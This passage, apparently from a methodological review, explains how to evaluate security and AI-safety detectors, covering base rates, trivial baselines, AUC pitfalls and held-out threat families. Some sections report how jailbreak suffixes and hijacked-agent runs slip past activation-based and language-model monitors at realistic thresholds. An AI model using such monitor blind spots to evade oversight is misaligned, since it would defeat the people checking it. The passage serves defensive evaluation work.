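CritBench doesn't measure transfer loss, because it has no matching tasks on an office network and no model built for substations. Live systems may be harder than files in every sector. CritBench also tests agents, often in the attacker's role, so its results are only indirect evidence about detectors. GPT-5.1, the best model tested, is well behind current models, which may make fewer of these mistakes.

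Sensor readings are even less like the text that language models train on. *Large language models can be zero-shot anomaly detectors for time series?* (2024) introduced SigLLM, an early method that turns readings into text and prompts a language model to find anything abnormal. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Research Rewrites the Role of AI in Safeguarding Sustainable Systems*, the researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral on 492 series with 2,349 anomalies, from 11 datasets that included readings from NASA satellites. Specialised models did about 30% better than the language models.

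SigLLM was compared with specialised detectors on the same data, so the gap in performance is close to a transfer loss. But an anomaly may be a worn part rather than an attack, and both language models are long out of date. Some of the loss may also have come from the data format. Zhou (2024), in *Can LLMs Understand Time Series Anomalies?*, found that models of that period understood time series better as images than as text. They could handle trivial anomalies, but there was no evidence that they understood subtle, realistic ones.

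### When the new domain is another language model

Probes also transfer poorly between language models, because each one depends on the internal activations of a particular model. When a company replaces the model, it normally has to collect new labels and train a new probe. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this with a detector that works on models it was not trained on.

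LEMON uses attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. Each layer of the model has many units, called heads, that compute these weights separately. Heads that do similar jobs can be in different places in different models. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared an attention measure in two models with 32 layers of 32 heads each, the correlation between heads in matching positions was only 0.04 for one hallucinated word. They therefore designed LEMON so that its output stays the same if the heads within a layer are reordered. LEMON also doesn't rely on corresponding layers having the same layer number in every model.

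Each of six language models was held out in turn. In the jailbreak test, LEMON used only the prompt to predict whether the attack would succeed. The better of two versions averaged an AUC of 0.650, ranging from 0.550 to 0.751 across the six models. The best alternative averaged 0.585, and ordinary probes trained on the other models averaged 0.472, which is no better than guessing.

Transfer did improve, but 0.650 is still low for a detector. The attack was also not new. Every prompt was a harmful request followed by the same 119-character string, which succeeded on about 8% of requests to one model and 52% to another. LEMON was predicting which models and requests the string would work on, not separating harmful prompts from benign ones.

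The jailbreak results also can't be used to measure transfer loss, because all the trained detectors had learned from models other than the one being tested. In a separate test on hallucinations, adding labelled examples from the new model improved LEMON's scores, so its transfer loss there was probably above zero. Measuring transfer loss for jailbreaks would require training a detector on each new model's own results and testing it on the same 750 prompts.

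## Scoring detection at realistic false-alarm rates

A test set usually contains a far higher share of threats than a detector would meet in use. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents under an attacker's control. Attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the test sets that mixed them with benign cases, and no evaluation varied that share. In actual use, the share of cases that are threats, called the *base rate*, may be one in 1,000 or less. At that rate, a detector that looks selective in a test can produce far more false alerts than correct ones.

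The zero-shot log study by Alghamdi and colleagues gives enough figures for readers to recalculate its results. Its main finding is that the best set-ups beat an earlier system's F1 by 11.40 points on insider threats and 31.50 points on network intrusion. But the same figures show weak detection of insider threats and no detection of network intrusion.

### Two models and two sets of simulated logs

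The insider data, CERT r5.2, simulates 18 months at a company with 2,000 employees, 99 of whom leak data, steal intellectual property or sabotage systems. The intrusion data, PicoDomain, simulates three days on a network with seven users. Alghamdi and colleagues sorted each user's log entries by time and cut them into windows of 10 entries for CERT and five for PicoDomain, each starting one entry after the previous one. They counted a window as malicious if any entry in it was malicious.

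The study's first language model scored each window from 0 to 1 on 17 risks for CERT and 20 for PicoDomain. In half of the set-ups, it also received the three most similar earlier windows from the same user. The second model labelled the windows from these scores alone, in chunks of 20. The researchers tried two open models in each role, Llama 3.1 8B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, both small by current standards. Every combination was run with and without the earlier windows, which made eight set-ups for each dataset.

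Each list of risks had to cover every kind of behaviour in the dataset's documented scenarios. The CERT thieves often copied files to USB drives, so the list included a score for risky USB use. The PicoDomain prompt also gave the addresses of the attackers' two command servers. A defender facing a new intrusion wouldn't have those addresses, and one who did could search the logs for them without a language model. The test was therefore easier than a new attack would be, which makes the poor result on PicoDomain more striking.

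Running the models on millions of windows would have cost too much. The researchers therefore kept bursts of malicious windows and the benign windows around them, up to 10 on each side for PicoDomain and up to 30 for CERT. For CERT, they used only each culprit's largest burst.

### Comparing F1 with flagging everything

A detector that flags every window has a recall of 100%, and its precision equals the share of windows that are malicious. If that share is $b$, its F1 is

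$$F_1 = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

On PicoDomain, this comes to 2 × 1,000 / (2 × 1,000 + 1,741), or 53.5%. On CERT, it is 2 × 4,410 / (2 × 4,410 + 5,161), or 63.1%.

| | PicoDomain | CERT r5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious windows | 1,000 | 4,410 |
| Benign windows | 1,741 | 5,161 |
| F1 from flagging everything | 53.5% | 63.1% |
| Best F1 in the study | 50.87% | 64.14% |
| MCC of the same set-up | 0.004 | 0.146 |

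All eight set-ups on PicoDomain scored below this baseline, and so did six of the eight on CERT.

Flagging everything is a fairer baseline for F1 than tossing a coin, as *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) showed. If a detector flags $c$ cases at random from a set that contains $a$ threats, and threats make up a fraction $b$ of the set, its expected F1 is $2cb/(a+c)$. This rises with $c$, so a detector with no information gets its best expected F1 by flagging every case. On PicoDomain, a coin toss would score about 42%, and a detector could beat that comfortably just by flagging more cases.

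van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, extend this idea to other metrics. Their baseline is the best expected score that any detector could get by flagging a random selection of cases, and for most metrics that means flagging nearly everything or nearly nothing. They call losing to it "a major warning sign". For accuracy on CERT, the better choice is to flag nothing, which scores 53.9%. The set-up with the best F1 has an accuracy of about 51.3%, so its one-point lead over the trivial baseline disappears when the metric changes.

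The MCC of 0.146 suggests that the CERT detector picked up some signal. Alghamdi and colleagues report that a result this strong is extremely unlikely by chance (p < 10⁻¹⁰), but their test treats the 9,571 windows as independent. Neighbouring CERT windows share nine of their ten entries, and all the windows come from 99 people, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies.

Choosing a set-up by F1 can also favour the less selective one. With DeepSeek in both roles on CERT, leaving out the earlier windows raised F1 from 58.36% to 61.72%. But it also raised false alarms from 3,447 to 4,490, and MCC, calculated from the published figures, fell from about 0.07 to 0.05.

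The 31.50-point improvement on PicoDomain has a similar problem. The earlier system, GABM, scored an F1 of 19.37%, but Alghamdi and colleagues estimate that only about 1.6% of its test cases were malicious, compared with 36.5% of theirs. Flagging everything in GABM's test would have scored about 3%, so GABM seems to have beaten that trivial baseline by a wide margin, while the new system scored below the same baseline on its own test. The researchers acknowledge that a like-for-like comparison isn't possible because GABM's labelling and sampling are not fully documented.

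### From the test set to a stream of real logs

The best CERT set-up had a recall of 94.47%, so it flagged about 4,166 of the 4,410 malicious windows. Its precision was 48.55%, so it must have flagged about 8,581 windows in all (4,166 / 0.4855), including about 4,415 benign ones. The test had 5,161 benign windows, so the false-positive rate was about 86%.

Precision at any other base rate follows from these two rates. If $\pi$ is the base rate, $R$ recall and $F$ the false-positive rate,

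$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

With one malicious window in 1,000, this gives

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9447}{0.001 \times 0.9447 + 0.999 \times 0.855} \approx 0.0011$$

or about 0.1%. In a million windows, the detector would raise 945 correct alerts and about 855,000 false ones. An analyst would do almost as well by picking windows at random. For half the alerts to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

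One malicious window in 1,000 is not an extreme assumption. Before sampling, one in 460 PicoDomain windows was malicious, and that simulation packed a whole intrusion into three days. Real networks can go much longer without an intrusion.

The 86% figure may be too pessimistic because every benign window in the test was close to an attack. An employee who is about to steal files may already be behaving oddly. The CERT instructions also told the second model that a low-risk window could be malicious if its neighbours looked risky, which would encourage false alarms near an attack. Ordinary windows might be easier, but even if their false-positive rate were ten times lower, precision at one in 1,000 would be only about 1.1%. The test also included no innocent employees. All the benign CERT windows came from the 99 culprits, and the researchers left out the two PicoDomain users who had done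 nothing wrong.

Alghamdi and colleagues acknowledge that precision would be lower on a mostly benign stream, and they claim no particular false-positive rate for real use. They attribute the failure on PicoDomain to an attack that left almost no signal in individual windows. They leave open whether the results would hold on other datasets or with other prompts, and they suspect that some of the second model's performance came from malicious windows arriving in bursts.

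The bursts could matter even more for other detectors tested on the same sample. Each CERT sequence has at most 30 benign windows before the burst and at most 30 after it. A rule that ignored the log entries, labeled the first 30 and last 30 windows benign, and flagged the rest would raise no false alarms. Based on the published totals, it would miss at most 779 of the 4,410 malicious windows, for an F1 of at least 90%. The model in this study received only 20 windows at a time, so it couldn't have applied this rule, but a model that received whole sequences could.

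### How much the benign cases matter

Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect of harder benign cases. One of their detectors was a logistic regression that used the tools an agent had called and features such as run length. At a fixed threshold, it wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign runs and 38.7% of those designed to be difficult. The table gives its precision if 2% of runs were attacks.

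| Benign cases in the test | Precision |
|---|---|
| Ordinary runs only | 11.7% |
| The test's own mix, 27% difficult | 7.6% |
| Difficult runs only | 3.9% |

Precision varies threefold across the rows, even though the detector and the base rate are the same in each. With the test's own mix, the detector would raise about 12 false alerts for every correct one, despite an AUC of 0.879, which many readers would consider good.

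A newer language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not reliably solve the problem. Abbasi and colleagues ran it with a prompt Meta had released for checking whether an agent's actions serve its user. On recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, it caught 88.3% of hijacked agents and flagged 3.8% of benign runs. At a base rate of 2%, its precision would be about 32%. On AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark, it flagged 31.3% of benign runs, and its precision at the same base rate would be about 5%.

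Larger models can achieve far lower false-positive rates than the two models in the CERT study. In *HIDBench*, nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, averaged a false-positive rate of 0.008% on one collection of host logs and 0.128% on a noisier one. But a model can get a low rate by flagging very little, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on one set of logs, where its recall was about 9%. The benchmark also takes its benign records from just before, during and just after each attack, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms a model would raise in a month without an attack.

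### Why a high AUC can hide missed attacks

AUC depends on every benign score, but a usable threshold depends on only the few highest. A detector can therefore have a high AUC and still catch no attacks at that threshold. Suppose every attack scores higher than 94% of benign prompts but lower than the other 6%. The AUC is 0.94. If the operator can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 5%, the threshold has to be above every attack's score, so the detector catches nothing, although it would catch every attack at a rate of 7%. In general, a detector that catches no attacks at a false-positive rate of 5% can still have an AUC as high as 0.95, and one that catches none at 1% can reach 0.99.

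*Beyond AUROC*, a November 2026 study of jailbreak detectors, tested MTK, which compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of known harmful and harmless prompts. One family of jailbreaks, SAA, adds a string of characters to a harmful request. The researchers set the threshold on real users' prompts, aiming for a 5% false-positive rate.

| Model that MTK monitored | AUC on SAA | SAA prompts caught |
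|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |

On Llama 2, raising the actual false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased detection from 11.4% to 100%. The SAA prompts had nearly identical scores, just below those of the most suspicious-looking benign prompts.

SAA was an extreme case, but detection was also poor more generally under a stricter false-positive limit. The study tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, each on four language models. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, none caught more than 41.6% of jailbreaks on average across twelve families, although average AUCs reached 0.962.

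Unfamiliar benign cases can cause the same failure. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) trained MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, to recognise malicious Windows software. It was almost perfect when the harmless programs were built with familiar tools. Canale then tested it on harmless programs built with a set of development tools missing from its training data. AUC was still 0.958, but at a false-positive rate of 1% or less the network caught no malware. It had scored 18% of the unfamiliar harmless programs above 0.999, so no threshold could catch malware without many false alarms.

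Canale also measures the share of attacks found before false alarms exceed ten a day, a limit that an operator can relate to a working day. It tested detection on a simulated company that produced about 415,000 log events daily. Matching events against known attack patterns found 73% of attacks, but with 4,640 false alarms a day. When false alarms were limited to 100 a day, it found 1%. A complete system that combined many weak signals and used Gemini 4 to review the resulting alerts found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day. On kinds of attack that Canale had held out during tuning, the same system found 17%. A developer who reported only the 61% would greatly overstate how well the system handles new attacks.

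### A good score from 200 cases

Small tests can make all these problems harder to see. In *From Flows to Words*, Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025) turned records of network connections into short texts and asked small language models whether each was an attack. They added simple warnings computed from the data, such as one for an unusually high packet rate. Their best result, a macro-F1 of about 0.78, came from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 200 connections. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for attacks and benign traffic.

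The model caught 87 of 102 attacks and wrongly flagged 28 of 98 benign connections. Its false-positive rate was about 29%, with a margin of error of nine points. If one in 1,000 connections were an attack, its precision would be about 0.3%.

Rehman and colleagues also ran larger tests, with weaker results. On 2,000 connections, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing on balanced data. They then chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on 300 of those connections and tested the model on the other 1,700. Recall was 100%, but the model flagged 750 of 851 benign connections. Its F1 was 0.69, compared with 0.67 for flagging everything. This matches Lipton and colleagues' proof that when a model's scores contain little information, tuning the threshold for F1 pushes it towards flagging everything.

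A smaller model in the same study, tested on about 1,000 connections, had a false-positive rate of only about 27%. It was clearly the more selective detector, but its F1 was slightly lower, at 0.68. The results table also includes a run with 50% precision and 100% recall, which is what flagging everything would produce on balanced data.

Boosted decision trees trained on labelled connections scored an F1 of about 0.95 on the dataset's full official test set. The language models had no such training, and they are small and now old, so a current model might do better. The comparison is still useful for choosing a detector for this kind of traffic, since the trees are also much faster.

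### What to report

An evaluator should state the share of threats in the test set and the base rate expected in use, then calculate precision at that base rate. If nobody knows the base rate, a range such as one in 100 to one in 10,000 is better than a single guess. The evaluator should also describe the benign cases and report separate false-positive rates for ordinary and difficult ones. Beside each headline score, the evaluator should give the best score a trivial detector could get on the same cases.

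Recall is most useful when measured at a false-positive rate fixed in advance, as in Zaro's tests at 1%. The rate should reflect how many false alarms the operator can handle. If a detector gave one verdict for each of Canale's 415,000 daily events, even a 0.1% rate would mean about 415 false alarms a day. The evaluator should set the threshold on benign traffic like the operator's own and check the actual rate on a separate sample. *Beyond AUROC* set MTK's threshold for a 5% rate on a tidy public collection of instructions, but the rate on real users' prompts was between 11.6% and 27.2%.

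Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many benign cases. One text classifier in the study by Abbasi and colleagues raised no false alarms on 825 benign runs, but its actual false-alarm rate could still have been above 0.4%. At a base rate of one in 1,000, its precision could be as low as about 15%.

Some prompted models answer only yes or no, so there is no threshold to adjust. The CERT detector worked this way, so nobody can tell from its results what it would catch at a false-positive rate of 1%. An evaluator can instead ask the model for a score, or use the probability it assigns to the word "true", as Abbasi and colleagues did with an open model. For a model that did not provide probabilities, they counted the steps it flagged in each run, which gives a coarser score.

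| What to report | Best CERT set-up |
|---|---|
| Share of threats in the test | 46.1% |
| Precision at a realistic base rate | About 0.1% at one in 1,000 |
| F1, with the trivial baseline | 64.14%, against 63.1% |
| Recall at a fixed false-positive rate | Unknown at 1%; 94.5% at about 86% |
| Results for each family | Not published for the four insider scenarios |

Results for each family matter most when the claim is about new threats. On Llama 3, MTK caught an average of 74.2% of jailbreaks across the twelve families, but almost none from SAA. The researchers then replaced 200 of the harmful prompts in MTK's reference collection with prompts resembling SAA. Detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. A developer who adds examples of a new attack therefore needs to retest the detector on all the old ones.

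## Inferring from tested threats to future ones

When a developer reports recall for each held-out family, at a false-positive rate an operator can live with, the results describe past threats. A buyer wants to know about next year's. The usual argument for treating the results as a forecast has three steps:

1. The detector caught these held-out families.
2. Future families will differ from the known ones about as much as the held-out families did.
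3. So the detector will catch future families at a similar rate.

More testing can confirm step 1 but not step 2, which is about threats that may not exist yet. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls a premise like step 2 a linking assumption because it links test cases to cases in actual use. Kaur writes about tests of whether AI models produce harmful output, but the same logic applies to detectors. Without a linking assumption, even a perfect test score puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

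Suppose a detector always misses one kind of attack, which makes up 0.1% of attacks today and 90% next year. A random test sample of 520 of today's attacks has a 59% chance of containing none of that kind. The detector could then score 100% on the test and still miss at least 90% of next year's attacks.

### Will future families resemble the tested ones?

Nobody can sample from future threats, so held-out families come from the past and are usually ones that somebody happened to record in large numbers. Zaro had to leave two families out of the experiment on CIC-IDS2017 because they had only 36 and 11 usable flows. One was infiltration, in which an intruder works from inside the network. Attacks that leave few records are hard to test on and may also be hard to detect.

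This kind of convenience sampling is common. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the review found that 27% of them relied at least partly on convenience samples, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

An evaluator can partly check step 2 by training a detector on everything up to some past date and testing it on families that appeared afterwards. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 3.2 million files that people first submitted to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. They trained an ensemble of decision trees on the first 52 weeks and tested it on the last 12. The ensemble caught 94.5% of the later malware at a false-positive rate of 1%.

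That looks like good support for step 2, but only about 1% of the malicious test files came from families that Joyce and colleagues identified as new. In a test of detecting these 2,709 files, from 75 families, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.90, compared with 0.997 for the whole test set. New families seem harder to detect, but how much harder is uncertain, because precision also falls when threats are rarer. Malicious files made up half of the whole test set but less than 1% of the test of new families.

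Joyce and colleagues also tested 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first. They mixed these with the same 303,000 benign files they had used for the new families, and the area fell to 0.57. There were more than twice as many of these malicious files as new-family files, which should have raised the area. Getting past existing defences therefore seems to have made a file much harder to detect than belonging to a new family did.

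This weakens step 2, because attackers choose attacks that defenders miss. A malware author can test a program against popular antivirus products before releasing it, and change it until none of them detects it. Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed more often than fixed tests suggest, which is why NIST, the US standards agency, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that security evaluations must keep evolving.

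Historical checks also leave out the threats that nobody found. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file benign if no antivirus product detected it at least 30 days after its first submission. If every product still missed a piece of malware by then, a new detector's correct detection would be scored as a false positive. The 75 new families have a similar bias, since each had at least 10 files that several products had recognised as malicious.

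Malware families that a model has already seen also change over time. *AndroTruth* (2025) tested how well models could name the families of Android malware. The models did much worse on later samples than in a random five-fold test, even when the family had appeared in the training data.

Expert judgement about which future attacks will be close to known ones can be unreliable, as Zaro's results show. All four detectors recognised distributed floods after training on single-machine ones, but when the convolutional network was trained on distributed floods and tested on single-machine ones, it caught only 4% of the flows, even though the two families are plainly related.

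A developer with several years of labelled threats can measure how well step 2 has worked. At the end of each year, the developer holds out the known families to forecast recall on new ones, then compares the forecast with the actual recall. If forecasts of 76%, 74% and 78% were followed by actual recalls of 60%, 71% and 45%, the next forecast needs a wide margin of error. Three years is a short record, though, and attackers may change their habits in the fourth.

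### Six families are a sample of six

Even if future families are like the tested ones, the test may still be too small. For example, a guardrail might catch all 1,000 prompts in each of six held-out jailbreak families. Prompts in the same family resemble one another, so a detector tends to catch or miss them together. The sample size for a claim about new families is therefore six, not 6,000.

*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) makes the same point about medical data. Researchers with 600 recordings of brain activity from 30 people have only 30 independent cases for estimating how a model will do on new people. Repeating the test with different random splits makes the score look more stable but doesn't add independent cases.

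If a detector misses a share $q$ of all families, its chance of catching $k$ randomly chosen ones is $(1-q)^k$. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the value of $q$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

For six families, this is 39%.

| Families tested, all caught | Share of families the detector could still miss |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
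| 16 | 17% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

By this standard, the 75 new families in EMBER2024 are an unusually good sample. Recall for each family would have supported a much stronger conclusion than the single pooled figure that Joyce and colleagues published. An evaluator who uses this table also has to decide before the test what counts as catching a family, such as recall of at least 80%.

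More prompts per family do help a little. If $n$ prompts come in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group, Kaur gives the effective sample size as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With six families of 1,000 prompts each and a within-family correlation of 0.5, the 6,000 prompts provide about as much information as 12 independent ones. Real correlations can be higher. The questions in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, come in groups of about 45 built from the same rule, with a correlation of about 0.9 within each group. This cuts the effective sample size roughly 40-fold, to about 130, and widens the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

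Counting repeated runs as new evidence can also make a result look more certain than it is. Zaro asked whether the detectors that best withstood altered attacks were also the best at catching held-out families. Social scientists call such agreement convergent validity, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the idea to 56 AI benchmarks. Zaro ran each of four detectors five times. Treating the 20 runs as independent would have made the evidence for a link look very strong (p < 0.001), but a test on the four detectors found only weak evidence (p = 0.21).

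### A forecast for the seventh family

Most detectors catch some members of a family and miss others, so a forecast has to allow for detection rates between zero and 100%. Zaro's random forest, the best of the four detectors on new families, is an example.

| Held-out family | Flows caught |
|---|---|
| Distributed floods | 100% |
| Single-machine floods | 98.8% |
| Botnet traffic | 94.0% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% |
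| Password guessing | 57.3% |
| Port scans | 48.1% |

The mean is 76.2% and the standard deviation, $s$, is 23.8 points. A *prediction interval* gives a range for the next single result, here the recall on a seventh family. If $\bar{x}$ is the mean and $k$ the number of families, the 95% interval is

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}} = 76.2 \pm 2.57 \times 23.8 \times 1.08 \approx 76 \pm 66$$

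where $t$ is a multiplier that allows for the small sample. The interval runs from about 10% to the ceiling of 100%. In other words, the six results are compatible with the detector catching nearly all of the next family or hardly any of it.

The average across many such families is less uncertain, but its 95% confidence interval still runs from 51% to 100%. Each run of Zaro's test included 14,642 attack flows, but they estimate that average only about as precisely as 19 independent flows would.

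NIST's *New Report* (2026) names two quantities that a single score can represent. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the items in the test, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on the wider population of similar items. Generalized accuracy needs wider margins of error because the test items are only one possible selection from that population, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

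The prediction interval for the random forest depends on several assumptions, all of them doubtful:

- **The seventh family comes from the same population as the six.** This is step 2 of the argument again.
- **The families are independent.** Two of the six are floods, so the sample is arguably closer to five.
- **The rates follow a bell curve.** Three are at least 94% and three are below 60%, with nothing between. The formula's upper limit of 142% is another sign of a poor fit.
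- **Each family's own rate is well known.** The 48.1% for port scans is an average of two runs at 81 to 85% and three at 23 to 26%. The figure for web attacks comes from only 32 flows per run.
- **Nothing else changes.** When Zaro tested the random forest on later traffic, its false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 1.6%.

An evaluator can use only the order of the results, without assuming that they follow a bell curve. If the six tested families and a new seventh all come at random from one population, each is equally likely to be the hardest. There is therefore a one-in-seven chance that the detector's catch rate on the seventh falls below 48.1%, the lowest so far. To reduce the chance of a new low to 5%, a test needs 19 families.

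*Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) reports recall on 16 held-out families of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. The full system can consult a language model, but this test did not use one. Recall ranged from 27.6% for WannaCry to 63.8% for Qilin, with a mean of 43.7%. In the main test on known families, the same system without the language model had a recall of 88.3%.

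The 95% prediction interval for a seventeenth family is about 15 to 73%. This is narrower than Zaro's because there are more families and their rates vary less. It is still far wider than the margin of 0.7 points from treating all 22,258 samples as independent.

Recall is 43.7% when averaged over families and 55.1% when averaged over samples, because three of the easier families supplied 76% of the samples. The higher figure is a fair estimate of recall on future samples if attacks arrive in the same mix, but 43.7% is the better estimate for the next unknown family.

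### Rival explanations

A model's score on held-out threats, whether good or bad, may not reflect its ability to recognise new ones. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, treat this as a question of internal validity, meaning whether the evidence supports a given interpretation of it. Each rival explanation for the score makes a prediction that an extra test can check.

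| Result | Rival explanation | Extra test | Sign that the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Exposure: the model had read about the threat | Use matched threats from after its knowledge cutoff | Recall falls further than an older reference detector's |
| Good | Similarity: the threat was close to a known family | Remove the closest family from training as well | Recall falls sharply |
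| Good | Shortcuts: something other than the threat gave the label away | Add benign cases from the same source, with the same format | The detector flags them too |
| Bad | Harder cases | Train a detector on the new kind of case, or ask experts | They also do badly |
| Bad | Different labelling rules | Relabel a sample under the rules used in training | The score recovers |
| Bad | Another task | Add new examples of what the detector was built to catch | It catches those |

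Labelling rules can lower a detector's score in ways that are easy to overlook. Zaro labelled the flows from failed attacks in CIC-IDS2017 as benign, following the advice of the dataset's makers. If a detector was trained on other data to flag failed attacks, its alerts on these flows would count as false positives.

Suppose a guardrail catches 92% of role-play jailbreaks, a family missing from its training data. It also catches 90% of similar jailbreaks written after its knowledge cutoff and 89% of those from an unfamiliar source, without flagging more benign prompts from that source. But recall on role-play falls to 41% when the developer also removes jailbreaks that invoke an administrator mode from the training data. Most of the original score is then explained by the similarity between the two families, so the developer should claim only that the guardrail is good at catching jailbreaks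 similar to known ones.

Several explanations can be partly right at once. Young's new prompts, for instance, were both newer and subtler than the public ones. Separating such explanations requires a different kind of test. Mukundan and colleagues show that when two explanations predict the same observations, no quantity of those observations can distinguish between them.

### Results from small or older models

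Many published results come from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and BERT. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a single study as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general, because the systems change quickly.

Old failures are an especially poor guide to future performance. A current frontier model may connect events across a long log where a model with eight billion parameters failed. It may also be allowed to use far more tokens. Many detection tests allow only one prompt and one answer, but *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis in which scores on cybersecurity tasks kept rising with the number of tokens a model could use, up to 50 million.

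Old successes may not carry over to new models either. In the hacking competition that NIST describes, more than 400 people tried to hijack AI agents built on 13 frontier models. The attacks' success rates differed sharply between models, and the more capable models were not consistently safer. Probes are even more closely tied to one model. In Fomin's study, the gap between cross-validation and held-out datasets was about half as large for the 8-billion-parameter model as for two smaller ones, but it barely shrank further at 27 billion. Nobody could confidently extrapolate from that to a frontier model.

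Tests meant to show how models will handle future threats need new threats as well as new models, because the attacks in an old test are probably in a new model's training text by now. A rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also calls for several model families, sizes or versions and more than one way of prompting them.

There is little evidence on current models. Even Canale's low score on held-out kinds of attack is weak evidence of what Gemini 4 could do with the full logs, because the model had no chance to catch an attack that the rest of the system had missed.

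Findings about test design, such as the weakness of random splits, are likely to stay valid longer than the scores, although the size of the errors caused by design flaws can change.

### The strongest claim for each kind of evidence

Mukundan and colleagues propose that anyone who relies on an AI system for an important decision should write a "validity case" that states the exact claim, the evidence for it, the uses it permits and what happens if the justification fails. To write one, a developer must also define terms such as "novel threat". *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that more than half of the 445 benchmarks reviewed had a contested definition of what they measured, or none.

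The table matches each kind of evidence to the strongest claim that a good result would justify. Every claim also needs a false-positive rate.

| Evidence | Strongest claim about the detector |
|---|---|
| Random split of one dataset | It detects more cases of the same kinds from the same source |
| Zero-shot test on attacks from before the knowledge cutoff | It detects documented attacks without labelled examples |
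| Threats from after the cutoff, with search turned off | It can detect these cases without having memorised them |
| Altered attacks | It withstands these alterations |
| One held-out family | It caught this family without labelled examples of it |
| Several held-out families | It has this average and range on these families, and this prediction interval for another from the same population |
| A held-out dataset | It works on this other source of data |
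| A synthetic threat and its benign twin | It can tell the two apart in this simulation |
| Real incidents and their synthetic twins, with matching results | Its synthetic scores are a fair guide to incidents like these |
| A small transfer loss | It does nearly as well in this sector as a detector built for it |
| Families that appeared after training | It would have caught this share of the new families that defenders went on to identify |
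| Any of these tests on an older model | The claim holds for that version of the model |

None of these results justifies the claim that a detector catches unknown threats in general, and a developer cannot combine two rows to support a broader claim. A detector that passes one test with a new family and another with a new source may still fail on a new family from a new source, which is how a real attack is likely to arrive. Similarly, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Societies Benchmark* that when language models imitate people answering surveys, doing well on one kind of validity did not establish the others.

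Within these limits, one could claim that Zaro's random forest, tested on a network it had trained on and flagging about 1% of benign flows, caught 48 to 100% of the flows from an attack family missing from its training data, depending on the family.
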